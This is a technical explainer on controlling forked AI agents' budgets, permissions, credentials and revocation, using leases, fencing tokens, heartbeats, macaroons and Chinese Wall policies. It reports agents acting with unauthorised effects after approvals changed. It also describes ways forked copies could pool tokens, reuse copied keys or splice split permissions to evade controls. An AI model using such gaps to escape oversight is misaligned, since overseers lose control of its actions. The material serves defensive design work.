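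Suppose the firm accepts a 1% chance that any of its copies leaks the customer list. It could then approve four actions with a risk of at most 0.25% each. The chance of at least one leak can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, even when the failures are related, as they may well be for copies. Eight copies with a 1% risk each therefore have a combined risk of at most 8%.

Wang charges the budget when a branch receives permission to act, not when it is created. Until then, the branch works in a sandbox, where outside controls make the specified harm impossible. Wang proves that, given the same checks and charges, this is never worse than permanently reserving part of the budget for every new branch, because many branches never act.

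The firm can also hold back the $75 until one copy is ready to buy, because the employee forked the purchasing agent to compare two suppliers and neither copy needs money for that. With eight copies, dividing the money in advance would give each $9.37, but if the firm waited, the copy that found the best offer could use the whole $75.

Risk is much harder to measure than money, partly because agents choose which actions to submit for approval. Suppose half of all actions carry no risk and the other half carry a 0.4% risk each. A monitor that reports 0.2% for every action is right on average. But if the agents ask for approval only in difficult cases, and those are the risky half, five approvals will use up the 1% budget in the ledger while their actual risks add up to 2%. Wang's guarantee requires estimates that remain valid given everything that led to the request. A trained monitor's score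 doesn't automatically meet that condition. Wang also tested the approach only in simulations.

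## Assigning permissions that cannot be divided

The firm can give A $45 and B $30, but it can't give each copy half of the permission to send outside email. If both copies hold that permission, each can write to anyone. The firm could divide a cap on messages, letting each copy send five an hour, but one email is enough to leak the customer list. The firm therefore still has to decide which copies may send email at all. It has four options and can choose differently for each permission.

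| Option | What happens to the email permission | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | A may send outside email and B may not | B has to ask A or wait |
| Narrowed | A may write only to suppliers and B only to customers | Somebody must know in advance what each copy needs |
| Counted | Both may send email, but the number of senders has a fixed limit | The firm has more senders to supervise |
| Withheld | Neither may send email until the firm has chosen one of them | Until then, no copy can do anything that needs a reply |

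### One holder or several

Exclusive assignment suits a permission that only one copy needs. The manager approved one refund, so a second holder would have no use for the approval. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, a fork may give a single-holder permission to at most one copy. The same rule applies when that copy forks, so the number of holders never rises.

For other permissions, exclusive assignment can defeat the purpose of forking. If an employee makes eight copies of an agent to summarise 48,000 customer records and only one may read them, the other seven have nothing to do. That copy could pass records to the others, but this would slow the work without making the data any safer, because all eight copies would hold customer data while the register listed only one holder.

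Zhu and Wang's general model avoids this by counting holders. Suppose the root grant allows eight readers. The predecessor starts with all eight places and can divide them among its copies much as it divides money, for example giving five to A and three to B. A copy needs at least one place to read the records, so A can later fork into at most five readers and B into at most three. If a copy has only one place, only one of its own copies can be a reader. The total number of readers never exceeds eight, however often the copies fork.

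The firm has to choose this number before it knows how much help the work will need. It also has to set a separate limit on the readers' combined speed. Counting has been tested less than exclusive assignment, the only kind that Zhu and Wang's program supports.

### Narrowing a permission with macaroons

In some computer systems, a program gains access to an object by holding a capability, a token that identifies the object and permits certain uses of it. A program with a capability to read and write a file can make a weaker one that only permits reading, and give it to a helper. This is called attenuation.

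*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token for web services called a macaroon. Any holder can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can produce the right string without the key, or work back from the string to the key.

Suppose the firm's email service has a secret key K. It creates a token with a random identifier, and two later holders each add a restriction:

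s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient is a supplier")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before noon on Friday")

Each result is the key for the next step. The finished token contains the identifier, the text of both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When a copy presents the token, the email service starts from K, repeats the three steps and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the email meets both restrictions.

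To remove the Friday deadline, a copy would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. If it only deleted the deadline from the text, the service would compute a different result and reject the token.

The holder of a macaroon can add restrictions to it without contacting the service that issued it. In Birgisson and colleagues' Python prototype, adding a restriction took about 55 microseconds and checking a macaroon took about 96. A restriction can also require fresh proof from another party, such as a login service confirming that a particular user is signed in. The firm could use this kind of restriction to require its broker's approval for every email.

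But macaroons are bearer tokens, so a fork copies them with the rest of the agent's memory. If the predecessor held the unrestricted token, A and B both have s₀ and can ignore any narrower token they receive. The firm therefore has to disable the original token or keep it outside the agent from the start.

Narrowing each copy's permission also doesn't limit the group's total. If A and B each receive a token that allows ten emails an hour to suppliers, suppliers may get twenty an hour. The HMAC check shows that nobody has removed a restriction from a token, but not how many tokens exist.

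The firm can prevent this overlap by giving A and B different suppliers, or by letting A send in the morning and B in the afternoon. But the copies can still pool their tokens. Birgisson and colleagues note that holders of macaroons can gain authority by gathering more of them, so if A passes its token to B, B can write to both sets of suppliers. Restricting each token to one network address would stop a copy on another machine from using a passed token, but perhaps not a copy on the same machine.

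### Waiting until one branch is chosen

As with the $75, the firm can withhold permission to place an order until the employee has chosen between the two suppliers.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* describes a similar procedure for files. When an agent splits into several branches, the system makes the original files read-only. Each branch reads the original of a file until it changes that file. The system then saves the changed version in the branch's own layer, which the other branches can't see.

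A branch that succeeds can commit, which applies all its changes to the originals in one step. Once the first branch commits, the system invalidates the others. A branch that fails can discard its layer without affecting anything else. Branches can also split again, and each new branch commits only to the branch directly above it.

The first branch to finish isn't necessarily the best, so the software includes a programming library with other patterns. One of them runs several branches and commits the branch with the highest score, which would suit the supplier comparison better.

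Isolating files in this way takes very little time. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original directory held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a one-kilobyte change also took about 0.3 milliseconds, and committing one megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. Reading a large file was slower, at 19% of normal speed, but a shortcut for unmodified files raised this to 82%. By comparison, a call to a language model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds. Each measurement is the median of ten trials on one modest computer. Results will differ on other machines, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

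The measurements cover only the file system. The design also includes a new operating-system function that would stop every process in a losing branch and let the winner take over the parent's process number. The designers had not built this function. Without it, a program started by a losing branch might keep running after its files became invalid.

File isolation also doesn't stop a branch from sending email. To withhold that permission, the firm would have to leave it unassigned in the ledger until the winning branch commits, then give it to that branch. *Fork, Explore, Commit* suggests a complementary method, effect gating, though this too is future work. A gateway would queue each branch's outside actions, then carry them out if the branch wins and discard them otherwise.

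A queue is enough for an order that B can draft now and send later, but not for a task where the next step depends on an answer. B can't negotiate a discount if its first offer never reaches the supplier, and it can't ask a customer which colour they want. Even looking up a price sends a request to the supplier's website. An agent that uses a hosted language model also sends its conversation to another company at every step, so it can't work in complete isolation.

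For such tasks, the firm has to allow some contact before it chooses a branch. It could let A write only to the first supplier and B only to the second, and let neither place an order. The losing copy's emails could not be recalled, but they would not commit the firm to buying anything, provided that the copy was careful about what it offered.

The manager may also withdraw an approval while the branches are working. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that just as the service carries out an action, it check that a grant covering that exact effect is still in force. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, from three agent products, about failures that this check addresses. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

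When a branch wins, the broker should check the approval again instead of relying on what the branch remembers, because it isn't safe to leave this check to the agent. Santos-Grueiro told five models the authorisation rule and let them act through a service. Timely notice of a change prevented nearly all unauthorised effects with three of the models and fewer with the other two. Without such notice, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by looking.

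### How split permissions recombine

Suppose the firm notices that its purchasing agent could email the customer list to a stranger, and adds a rule that no agent may both read customer records and send outside email. At the next fork, the firm lets copy A read the records and copy B send outside email, but both copies can open the same project folder, so the list could still pass from A to B and be emailed out.

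1. A reads the customer list, which it is allowed to do.
2. A saves a summary, with names and addresses, in the project folder.
3. B opens the summary, because it may read project files.
4. B attaches the summary to an email to a supplier, to whom it is allowed to write.

Every step passes its own check, but the customer list still leaves the firm. This can happen without either copy being malicious. For example, B might attach the summary because it thinks the supplier needs the delivery addresses.

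Zhu and Wang call this a relational splice. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A filter that checks each agent's contribution for the complete code finds nothing.

Checking each action more carefully can't catch every violation. According to *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), Pandey and colleagues proved that some violations can't be detected by any monitor that checks actions locally and never raises a false alarm. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. If the assistant chooses which free times to offer based on the user's private reasons, an observer could learn something about those reasons from the pattern. But the assistant could properly have made each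 offer, so a single offer gives a monitor no grounds for blocking it.

Splitting permissions between A and B resembles separation of duties, a practice that began in accounting and prevents one person from controlling an entire sensitive process. For example, one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. This protects the process because the second employee is willing to refuse. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the separation turns into self-approval where agents can approve one another. B isn't even assigned to check A's work, only to send the result.

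Some of the examples in *L3M* restrict what passes between the agents as well as what each may do. For example, one agent builds a program and another runs it. The builder can't run the program, and the runner can't change it and identifies it by its hash. Neither has network access while working. A and B, by contrast, can exchange any text.

### Checking actions, holdings or history

The firm can stop the leak at the last step if the broker checks the complete action. Zhu and Wang represent an action as a set of connected facts, including the operation, the data, its source and its destination. B's email sends customer data to a supplier. A's grant covers customer data but not sending it outside, and B's grant covers sending email to suppliers but not customer data. No single grant covers the whole combination, so the broker blocks the email. Checking each element separately against a merged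 list of the two grants would miss the problem, because every element would be on the list.

This remedy blocks very little legitimate work, because B can still ask suppliers about keyboards. But it works only if the broker knows where the text of an email came from. Language models constantly summarise and reword what they read, so B's email may no longer look like customer data. Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that the broker's description of each action preserves every connection that matters. They say the broker should treat unknown facts cautiously, but if it refused every email of uncertain origin, B could send very few.

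Another remedy is to forbid certain pairs of permissions across all live copies. While any copy can read customer records, no copy may send outside email. The firm already forbids any one agent to hold both permissions, but that rule didn't help. Zhu and Wang's general model allows a rule that covers all copies, although their test program doesn't implement it. The broker can enforce such a rule without knowing what an email contains.

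This rule stops harmless emails too, and it has a gap. Suppose A reads the records on Monday and then loses that permission. On Tuesday no live copy can read them, so the firm may let B send email, even though A's summary is still in the folder. To close the gap, the firm has to consider what the copies have already read as well as what they may read now.

Financial firms have long had a rule of this kind. An analyst who has seen the confidential plans of one oil company may not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this rule into a mathematical model. They group companies into conflict classes, such as oil companies or banks, and record everything that each user has read. A user may open a new file r only if, for every file c that the user has already read,

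class(c) ≠ class(r) or company(c) = company(r).

An analyst may start with any oil company's files. After opening a file from Oil Company A, the analyst can read more of that company's files and those of a bank, but nothing from Oil Company B.

Brewer and Nash also concluded that the access history must belong to the user rather than to each combination of user and process. Otherwise, an analyst could read one oil company's files in one process and its competitor's in another. Copies of an agent raise the same problem, because A and B are separate processes that can exchange notes. Zhou and Zhang report that *Bounded Agents* rejects forbidden combinations of actions by keeping a history for each session. If a fork counts as a new session with an empty history, the rule fails in the way Brewer and Nash described.

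The firm needs one shared history for every copy under the root grant. Giving B a copy of the predecessor's history would also fall short, because it wouldn't include what A reads after the fork. With a shared history, the firm can put reading customer records and sending outside email in the same conflict class, so that once A opens a record, neither copy can send outside email.

If two suppliers submit confidential bids and the firm treats them as competitors, a shared history stops A and B from reading one bid each, even though the employee made the fork to compare them. Brewer and Nash prove that a conflict class with n companies needs at least n users if every company's files are to have a reader. Under a shared history, all the copies of an agent count as one user, so forking doesn't help. The firm would need a separately authorised agent for each bid, or versions of the bids that don't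 reveal whose they are, which Brewer and Nash let everyone read.

They also limit writing, because one analyst could put an oil company's secrets in a bank's file, where a colleague who works for a competing oil company might read them. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, points out that under their rule, a user who has read two companies' files can't write anything. He argues that the limit should apply to each process, not to the person, so that an analyst could work for a bank in one process and for an oil company in another. He accepts the remaining risk because a dishonest analyst could pass on secrets by telephone anyway, and the computer system only needs to stop programs from leaking them without the analyst's knowledge.

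That reasoning doesn't directly apply to agents, because A and B are themselves programs that could leak data without anyone knowing. But Sandhu also proposes labelling every file with the companies whose information it contains, and the firm could label messages between copies in a similar way. Anything A writes after reading customer records would be labelled "customer data", regardless of its content. B could keep emailing suppliers unless it opened one of these messages, in which case it would receive the same label and lose its permission to send outside email.

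| Event | Judge the complete action | Forbid the pair among live copies | Share one history | Label messages and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B tries to email A's summary unchanged | Refused, if the broker recognises its origin | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| B rewords the summary first | Possibly allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A loses access to the records, and B then tries to send the summary | Refused, if the broker recognises its origin | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
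| B has received nothing from A and asks a supplier about keyboards | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

Labels seem the best choice when the copies can do most of their work separately. B can't remove its label by rewording a text, because the label depends on what B has opened, not on what it writes. But the copies must have no unlabelled way to communicate, such as an ordinary shared project folder. If they have to exchange notes often, B will soon receive the label too, and someone at the firm will have to review its emails before they go out.

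## Credentials that only one copy can use, and how to revoke them

Giving A and B different permissions works only if services can tell A's requests from B's. Suppose both copies still have the predecessor's email token in memory. A uses it to email a supplier, and B uses it to email a customer. The email service receives two requests with the same valid token, just as it would if one agent had sent both emails.

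To separate the copies, the firm has to give each one a credential that the other can't present. It also needs a way to withdraw that credential, even from a copy that is offline.

### Tying a token to a private key

Many web services use a standard called OAuth to let a program act for a user. Its access tokens are normally bearer tokens. An extension described by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, ties each token to a private key:

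1. The agent creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which lets others check them.
2. When the agent asks for a token, it signs the request, and the server ties the new token to the agent's public key.
3. With every later request, the agent sends a freshly signed proof. The proof covers the address and type of the request, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token.
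4. The email service checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to that key.

A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof, and can't reuse an intercepted one if the service records the identifiers it has already received. But if the private key is in the agent's memory, a fork copies it along with the token. B can then sign a new proof with a new identifier for every email, and each proof passes all the checks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, acknowledges in its 2025 security guidance that anyone who obtains both the token and the key can get around this protection.

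What a copy can do therefore depends on where the key is.

| Where the private key is | A copy on the same machine | A copy on another machine |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's memory or files | Can sign | Can sign |
| In a security chip that signs for any program on the machine | Can sign | Can't sign, unless it can reach the first machine |
| With a host program that checks which process is asking | Can sign only under its own name | Can't sign, unless it can reach the first machine and pass the check |
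| Each copy must obtain a new key | Needs its own authorization | Needs its own authorization |

A security chip prevents anyone from extracting the key, but not from using it. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker who runs code inside the client can still request signatures while the client is online, and can send the signed proofs from a different device. A snapshot could also include unused proofs that were signed in advance. A service can block these proofs by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. A security module simulated in software gives no protection if the snapshot includes it.

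*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes creating an agent's keys in secure hardware, with a separate key for each service. The hardware provides evidence that the key is genuine, and a person approves a plain-language description of what the agent may do. If the agent delegates work, the helper's key needs its own hardware evidence, and the helper's permissions must fall within the agent's. A copy on a new machine would have to go through this process before it could act. But the rule on permissions, like other limits applied to each helper separately, would let two helpers each receive the whole $75.

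An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a broker that gives each agent instance its own identity and a single-task token when the instance starts. This works for forks that go through the broker. If somebody clones the virtual machine afterwards, the clone has the same identity as the original unless the key is stored where the clone can't reach it.

Proposed standards for agent identity take a similar approach. *AI Identity* describes proof tokens for workloads (running processes), and these tokens also require a new signature for each request. Deochake reports in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026) that a 2026 IETF draft also treats agents as workloads. Giving each workload its own name helps when a fork is registered, but a signature still can't distinguish two processes that hold the same key.

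### Detecting a second holder of a refresh token

Access tokens usually expire quickly, so OAuth also has refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Some servers replace the refresh token each time, which is called rotation. This lets them detect some forks:

1. The predecessor holds refresh token R1, and a fork gives it to both A and B.
2. A exchanges R1 for a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The server marks R1 as used.
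3. B presents R1. The server sees a second use and concludes that there are two holders.
4. The server revokes R2, so neither copy can get another access token until someone authorises it again.

If B had refreshed first, A would have presented the used token instead, so the server can't tell from the order which copy is legitimate. The IETF's guidance is therefore for the server to revoke the active token. After an ordinary fork, there may be no thief, only two copies that the firm hasn't chosen between.

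Detection can also come late. Suppose access tokens last an hour and the agent forks just after receiving one. Both copies can use it for the full hour. A then refreshes, B tries to refresh with the same old refresh token a few seconds later, and the server detects the reuse and revokes R2. But A already has a new access token, and unless the server revokes that too, A can keep using it for nearly another hour. If B finishes within the first hour and never refreshes, the server won't detect the fork at all.

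False alarms are possible too. If the server's reply to A gets lost, A may send R1 again and look like a second copy. An agent restored from an old checkpoint may also present a used token, even though it is the only instance running.

The IETF requires servers to use either rotation or key-bound refresh tokens for programs that can't authenticate themselves. Software may implement only part of this by default. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*, the documentation for a widely available OAuth library, explains that rotation is on by default but that developers must turn on the setting that revokes every related token when one is reused. Without that setting, presumably whichever copy happens to refresh first keeps access and the other copy's refresh fails.

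Rotation is therefore more useful for detecting unregistered clones than for running two copies on purpose. For a planned fork, the firm should authorise B separately and give it its own refresh token.

### Fencing a paused predecessor with a rising number

A separate key doesn't help when the firm replaces an agent that may still be running. The old agent's key is genuine, and the agent may have no record that it was replaced. A fencing number solves this problem. The ledger gives each new holder of an entitlement a higher number than the previous holder's, and the protected service rejects any request with a number lower than the current one.

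Suppose the predecessor holds number 7 for spending the $75:

1. The predecessor confirms that it may still spend and prepares a $60 order. Before it sends the order, its virtual machine freezes.
2. The firm gets no response, assumes the agent has crashed, and registers a successor with number 8.
3. The ledger tells the payment service to accept nothing below 8 for this budget.
4. The successor starts and places its own $60 order with number 8. The service accepts it.
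5. The frozen machine resumes. The predecessor sends the order it had prepared, with number 7, and the service refuses it.

The predecessor's check was correct when it made it. Checking more often inside the agent wouldn't remove the problem, because the agent could freeze between any check and the order that follows it. The service therefore has to compare the numbers when it receives the order.

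Step 3 must come before step 4. Some services record a new number only when the successor first uses it. If the predecessor wakes before then, 7 is still the current number and the service accepts the order. The successor might then spend the same money. The single replacement transaction that Zhu and Wang require avoids this gap.

The fencing number also has to be part of a signed credential, or the predecessor could write 9 itself. Every service that can carry out the action has to check the number, because a second payment service that doesn't would still accept the old order.

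Like a rollback counter, a fencing number only goes up, but it identifies the current holder, not the latest saved state. It can't tell exact clones of the successor apart, because each clone holds number 8. A service also shouldn't apply a single "highest number wins" rule to A and B after a planned fork. If A had number 8 and B had number 9, the service would reject A's requests after B's first one. The firm can prevent this by keeping separate numbers for A's $45 and B's $30, so that replacing one copy doesn't affect the other.

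### Leases and the longest possible overlap

Fencing works only if the service receives the new number. If the service has lost its connection to the ledger, the firm can limit the old agent with a lease, a permission that lapses at a set time unless the ledger renews it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across computers.

If the firm waits for the lease to end before starting a successor, and allows for clock error, the two agents never overlap. If the firm can't wait, it can calculate the worst case. Suppose the old agent's lease ends at time E, and the successor starts earlier, at time S, both by the ledger's clock. The service refuses the old agent when its own clock reaches E. If that clock is at most ε seconds behind the ledger's, this happens no later than E + ε. Therefore

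overlap ≤ (E − S) + ε,

which is the remaining lease plus the clock error. If the old agent can spend at most v dollars per second, then

extra spending ≤ v × (E − S + ε).

The old agent also can't spend more than its remaining balance, so the extra spending is at most the smaller of the two amounts.

For example, the firm loses contact with the purchasing agent after the agent has spent $25, and starts a successor when the old lease has 50 seconds left. The payment service's clock is at most 10 seconds slow, so the two agents can overlap for up to 60 seconds. The service limits each agent to spending $30 in any 60 seconds.

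| What the firm does | Already spent | Successor's budget | Most the old agent can add | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the successor $75 immediately | $25 | $75 | $30 | $130 |
| Gives the successor $45 and holds back $30 | $25 | $45 | $30 | $100 |
| Waits 60 seconds and deducts any late spending | $25 | Up to $75 | $0 | $100 |

In the second row, the firm can release any part of the $30 that the old agent didn't spend, once it has the payment service's records. The third row also depends on those records, because the old agent may have made a purchase while the firm was waiting.

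The $30 limit has to apply to any 60-second period. If the service counted by clock minute instead, the old agent could spend $30 just before noon and another $30 just after. Without a limit on the spending rate, it could spend its whole $75 in one order.

The formula also requires the service to check the lease when a request arrives. If only the agent checks it, the agent may freeze after the check and send the request long after the lease has ended.

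A shorter lease reduces the possible loss but makes legitimate agents stop sooner when they can't reach the ledger. A lease stops a copy only if that copy can't renew it. If A and B share credentials, both can request renewals, so the ledger must identify which copy's lease it is renewing.

### Revoking a copy and all its descendants

The firm may also want to stop a copy before its lease ends, for instance because a malicious web page has manipulated it. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci argues that an expiry date shortens the period in which an agent can misuse an old permission but doesn't replace revocation. A permission should end when the reason for it ends, even if it hasn't expired.

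Suppose somebody manipulated B, number 3 in the register, before it forked into copies 4 and 5. Copy 5 is on an employee's offline laptop. When the firm discovers the manipulation, it wants to stop every copy that descends from B.

Zhu and Wang solve this with a permanent record of revoked ancestors. The firm adds number 3 to it once and doesn't have to find or contact the descendants. When the laptop reconnects and copy 5 asks to send an email, the broker looks up its lineage, 5 → 3 → 1, finds number 3 on the list, and refuses. It blocks copy 4 too. A's lineage is 2 → 1, so A can continue.

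The list has to be permanent because a copy can stay offline indefinitely. If the firm deleted old entries after a month, a laptop that reconnected after two months would pass the check. The list doesn't need to grow with the number of copies, though, since one entry covers all of B's descendants.

This method can stop clones that the firm doesn't know about. An unregistered clone of copy 5 has to present number 5 to the broker, so the broker refuses it for the same reason. The method works only if the clone has no credential it can use without the broker and the register records the lineage correctly.

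If copy 4 has done valuable work, the firm may want to keep it running. Zhu and Wang require a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked lineage. A manager would have to review copy 4 and authorise it separately, because a grant passed on by B's other descendants wouldn't count.

Bucci also points out that using a permission and revoking it can happen at the same moment, so one has to be treated as coming first. The broker must check the current list before every action. If it uses an hour-old list, a revoked copy may keep its access for an extra hour. In Zhu and Wang's design, a broker that can't obtain current records refuses the action or leaves it pending.

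### Requiring recent proof from a parent

Deochake proposes a method for services that can't contact a central authority. He describes a coding agent that starts 50 helpers, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator notices that the main agent is introducing security flaws and stops it, but the helpers can keep changing code until their tokens expire.

In one design, the parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat. A helper attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the combination with its own key. The service checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age, using a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the helpers lose access once the last one is too old.

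With the recommended settings, time is divided into 10-second slots and the parent signs one heartbeat per slot. The service accepts a heartbeat from the current slot or any of the three before it. If the parent stops immediately after signing at the start of a slot, its last heartbeat works for the rest of that slot and for three more, or 40 seconds. A slow clock at the service adds to this:

time until refusal ≤ 30 seconds + 10 seconds + clock error.

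Deochake's measurements mostly agree with this formula.

| Test | Longest measured access after the parent stopped | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 49 agents in four levels, with the top agent stopped | 16.0 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Service's clock 30 seconds slow | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |

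In another test, the service refused a helper's helper after 8.16 seconds, over the stated limit of 8. The difference may only be due to how often the test tried to connect.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Deochake stopped a parent agent while its five helpers were making tool calls continuously. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the helpers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats cut the helpers off sooner without slowing them down. In a separate test, a helper received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. The helper kept making calls after its access ended, but all ten failed.

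Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this figure comes from comparing a 40-second limit with a one-hour token. A 40-second OAuth token would give a similar limit. The advantage of heartbeats is that neither the helper nor the service has to contact a central server to keep access current, although heartbeats still have to reach the helper.

That dependence can interrupt legitimate work. If a helper receives no heartbeats for about 40 seconds, the service refuses it, as if the operator had stopped the parent. In a simulation that randomly dropped 10% of heartbeats, the service wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. A one-minute network failure would affect every helper behind it.

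Heartbeats also don't distinguish exact copies. Deochake tested this by copying a helper's key and latest heartbeat to an attacker. Both the helper and the attacker could connect while the parent was running, and both lost access within 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. Withholding heartbeats from only one helper may not cut it off, because the protocol uses the same heartbeat for all of a parent's helpers. The excluded helper could get the heartbeat from another helper, for instance through a shared folder, and sign it with its own key.

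A fork of the parent would be more serious. If the parent's signing key is in its memory, a clone can keep producing valid heartbeats after the operator stops the original. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is in secure hardware and can't be extracted. Even then, a clone on the same machine might be able to get signatures from the hardware, so the operator has to disable signing as well as stop the original.

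The predecessor is a poor choice of parent for A and B, because a fork may end it. The firm could instead send heartbeats from a small service that represents the root grant. A and B would then stop soon after the firm stopped that service, but an outage of the service would also stop them.

### The history needed for later revocations

Each copy so far has had one parent, so it is clear what the copy loses when the firm revokes an ancestor. But an agent can also receive the same permission from several sources. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of an agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the firm withdraws one authorisation, the agent should lose only the authority that depended on it.

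The current list of permissions isn't enough to decide this. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, describe an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation revokes the manager's grant. The same problem can occur with B's permission to send email:

| | B's permission comes only from the manager | B also has a direct grant from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Before revocation | B may send email | B may send email |
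| The firm revokes the manager's permission | B loses its permission | B keeps its permission |

Before the revocation, a list that records only who may send email is the same in both cases. A broker that kept only this list could not determine afterwards whether B should keep its permission. A wrong choice would either leave B with a permission the firm had meant to end or block work the firm had approved separately for B.

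Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose authority passes along a chain from the firm to agent 1, then to agent 2, and so on to agent N. Any earlier member of the chain could also have granted the permission directly to a later one. These additional grants don't change who has the permission now, but each may decide who keeps it after a revocation. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible additional grants, and each may be present or absent, so there are at least

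2^(N(N−1)/2)

histories that look the same now but can require different decisions later. With two agents there are two, as in the table. With eight there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million.

The storage needed is still small, since recording which of the 28 additional grants exist takes only 28 bits. In general, the storage needed for one permission grows roughly with N², compared with N if nobody can ever revoke anything. For a firm with a few dozen copies, keeping the right records is harder than finding space for them.

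Allowing only one source for each permission reduces the history needed. It also means that B can't keep a second grant as a backup, so if the only source disappears, B loses the permission and the firm has to authorise it again. The rule may still be reasonable for copies of one agent, since it makes the result of each revocation easy to predict.

The firm also has to decide what happens to B's grant if it later restores the manager's permission. Choi and colleagues analyse two rules. Under the first, revoking the manager's permission deletes the grants that depended on it, so B needs a new one. Under the second, B's grant stays on record and becomes active again when the manager's permission returns. The second rule is convenient after a mistaken revocation, but it could reactivate copies that the firm has forgotten, so deletion is the safer default for an agent that forks often.

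An agent's own summary of past events is a poor place to keep this history. Choi and colleagues gave four language models pairs of cases that looked alike but required opposite decisions. With only a short extract of the events, the models answered both cases correctly in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

Those scores don't mean that the models reasoned badly from the extracts. In a related test with GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so the model couldn't have used them to tell the cases apart. But in other tests, models gave wrong answers even when their notes contained what they needed. The ledger should therefore keep the record of who granted what, and when a copy tries to act, the broker should make the decision from that record.

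## Requiring the copies to approve jointly

A broker that can tell A's requests from B's can also wait until both copies have approved an order. This makes joint holding practical. Under this rule, the last of the four inheritance rules, the $75 stays in one balance, and the broker pays from it only when both approve.

The firm doesn't have to insist on every copy. It could accept any two of three, or one copy and an outside approver such as the manager. Suppose the broker can reach each copy 95% of the time, and each copy wrongly approves 10% of the bad orders it sees. If the copies fail independently of one another, the rules compare like this:

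| Who must approve | Enough copies are reachable | A bad order passes when every copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two copies | 99.8% | 19% |
| Both of two copies | 90.3% | 1% |
| Any two of three copies | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| All three copies | 85.7% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three copies looks like a good compromise if the copies fail independently, but that assumption is doubtful. The copies may run on the same server and go offline together, and they may make the same mistakes.

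A rule that requires every copy to approve also becomes harder to satisfy with each fork. With eight copies, the broker can reach all of them only 66% of the time. The firm should therefore fix the number of approvers in advance. If A forks, only one of its copies takes over A's place as an approver.

### A payment that needs both copies

Suppose A wants to buy a $60 monitor and the firm requires approval from both copies.

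1. A signs a description of the order, which includes the supplier, the price, an order number and a deadline one hour away.
2. The broker reserves $60 and sends the same description to B.
3. B checks the order and signs the same description.
4. The broker confirms that both signatures match the order and that both copies still hold their places. It pays once and marks both approvals as used, so that a restored copy can't present them again.

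If the supplier raises the price to $65 before step 4, the signatures no longer match and both copies have to approve again.

If B is offline, the order waits. After an hour, A's approval lapses and the broker releases the $60. The broker shouldn't treat silence as consent, and it shouldn't let A declare that B has crashed, because A could then approve its own orders. Someone at the firm has to decide that B is gone, fence it, and give its place to a successor or to the manager.

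If B refuses, A can change the order or ask the manager to decide. But A shouldn't be able to keep submitting the same order until B agrees, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If B had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving on each attempt, five attempts would give a 41% chance of at least one approval. The broker can prevent this by recording the refusal and applying it to B's copies, since A might otherwise submit the order to a new fork of B.

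### Joint and several authority in law

The firm's original grant to "the purchasing agent" doesn't specify whether two copies must act together. A similar question arises when someone appoints two or more people to manage their affairs. Lawyers call the appointment joint if the appointees must act together, and joint and several if they can act together or separately.

Under the UK's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can choose either arrangement or require joint action for only some matters. If the document doesn't specify, the appointment is joint.

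New Hampshire and West Virginia use the same model law but have opposite defaults for people appointed as coagents. *Coagents and Successor Agents* in the New Hampshire Revised Statutes (2019) requires them to act jointly unless the document appointing them provides otherwise. The West Virginia Legislature's *Coagents and successor agents* lets each act without the others' consent by default.

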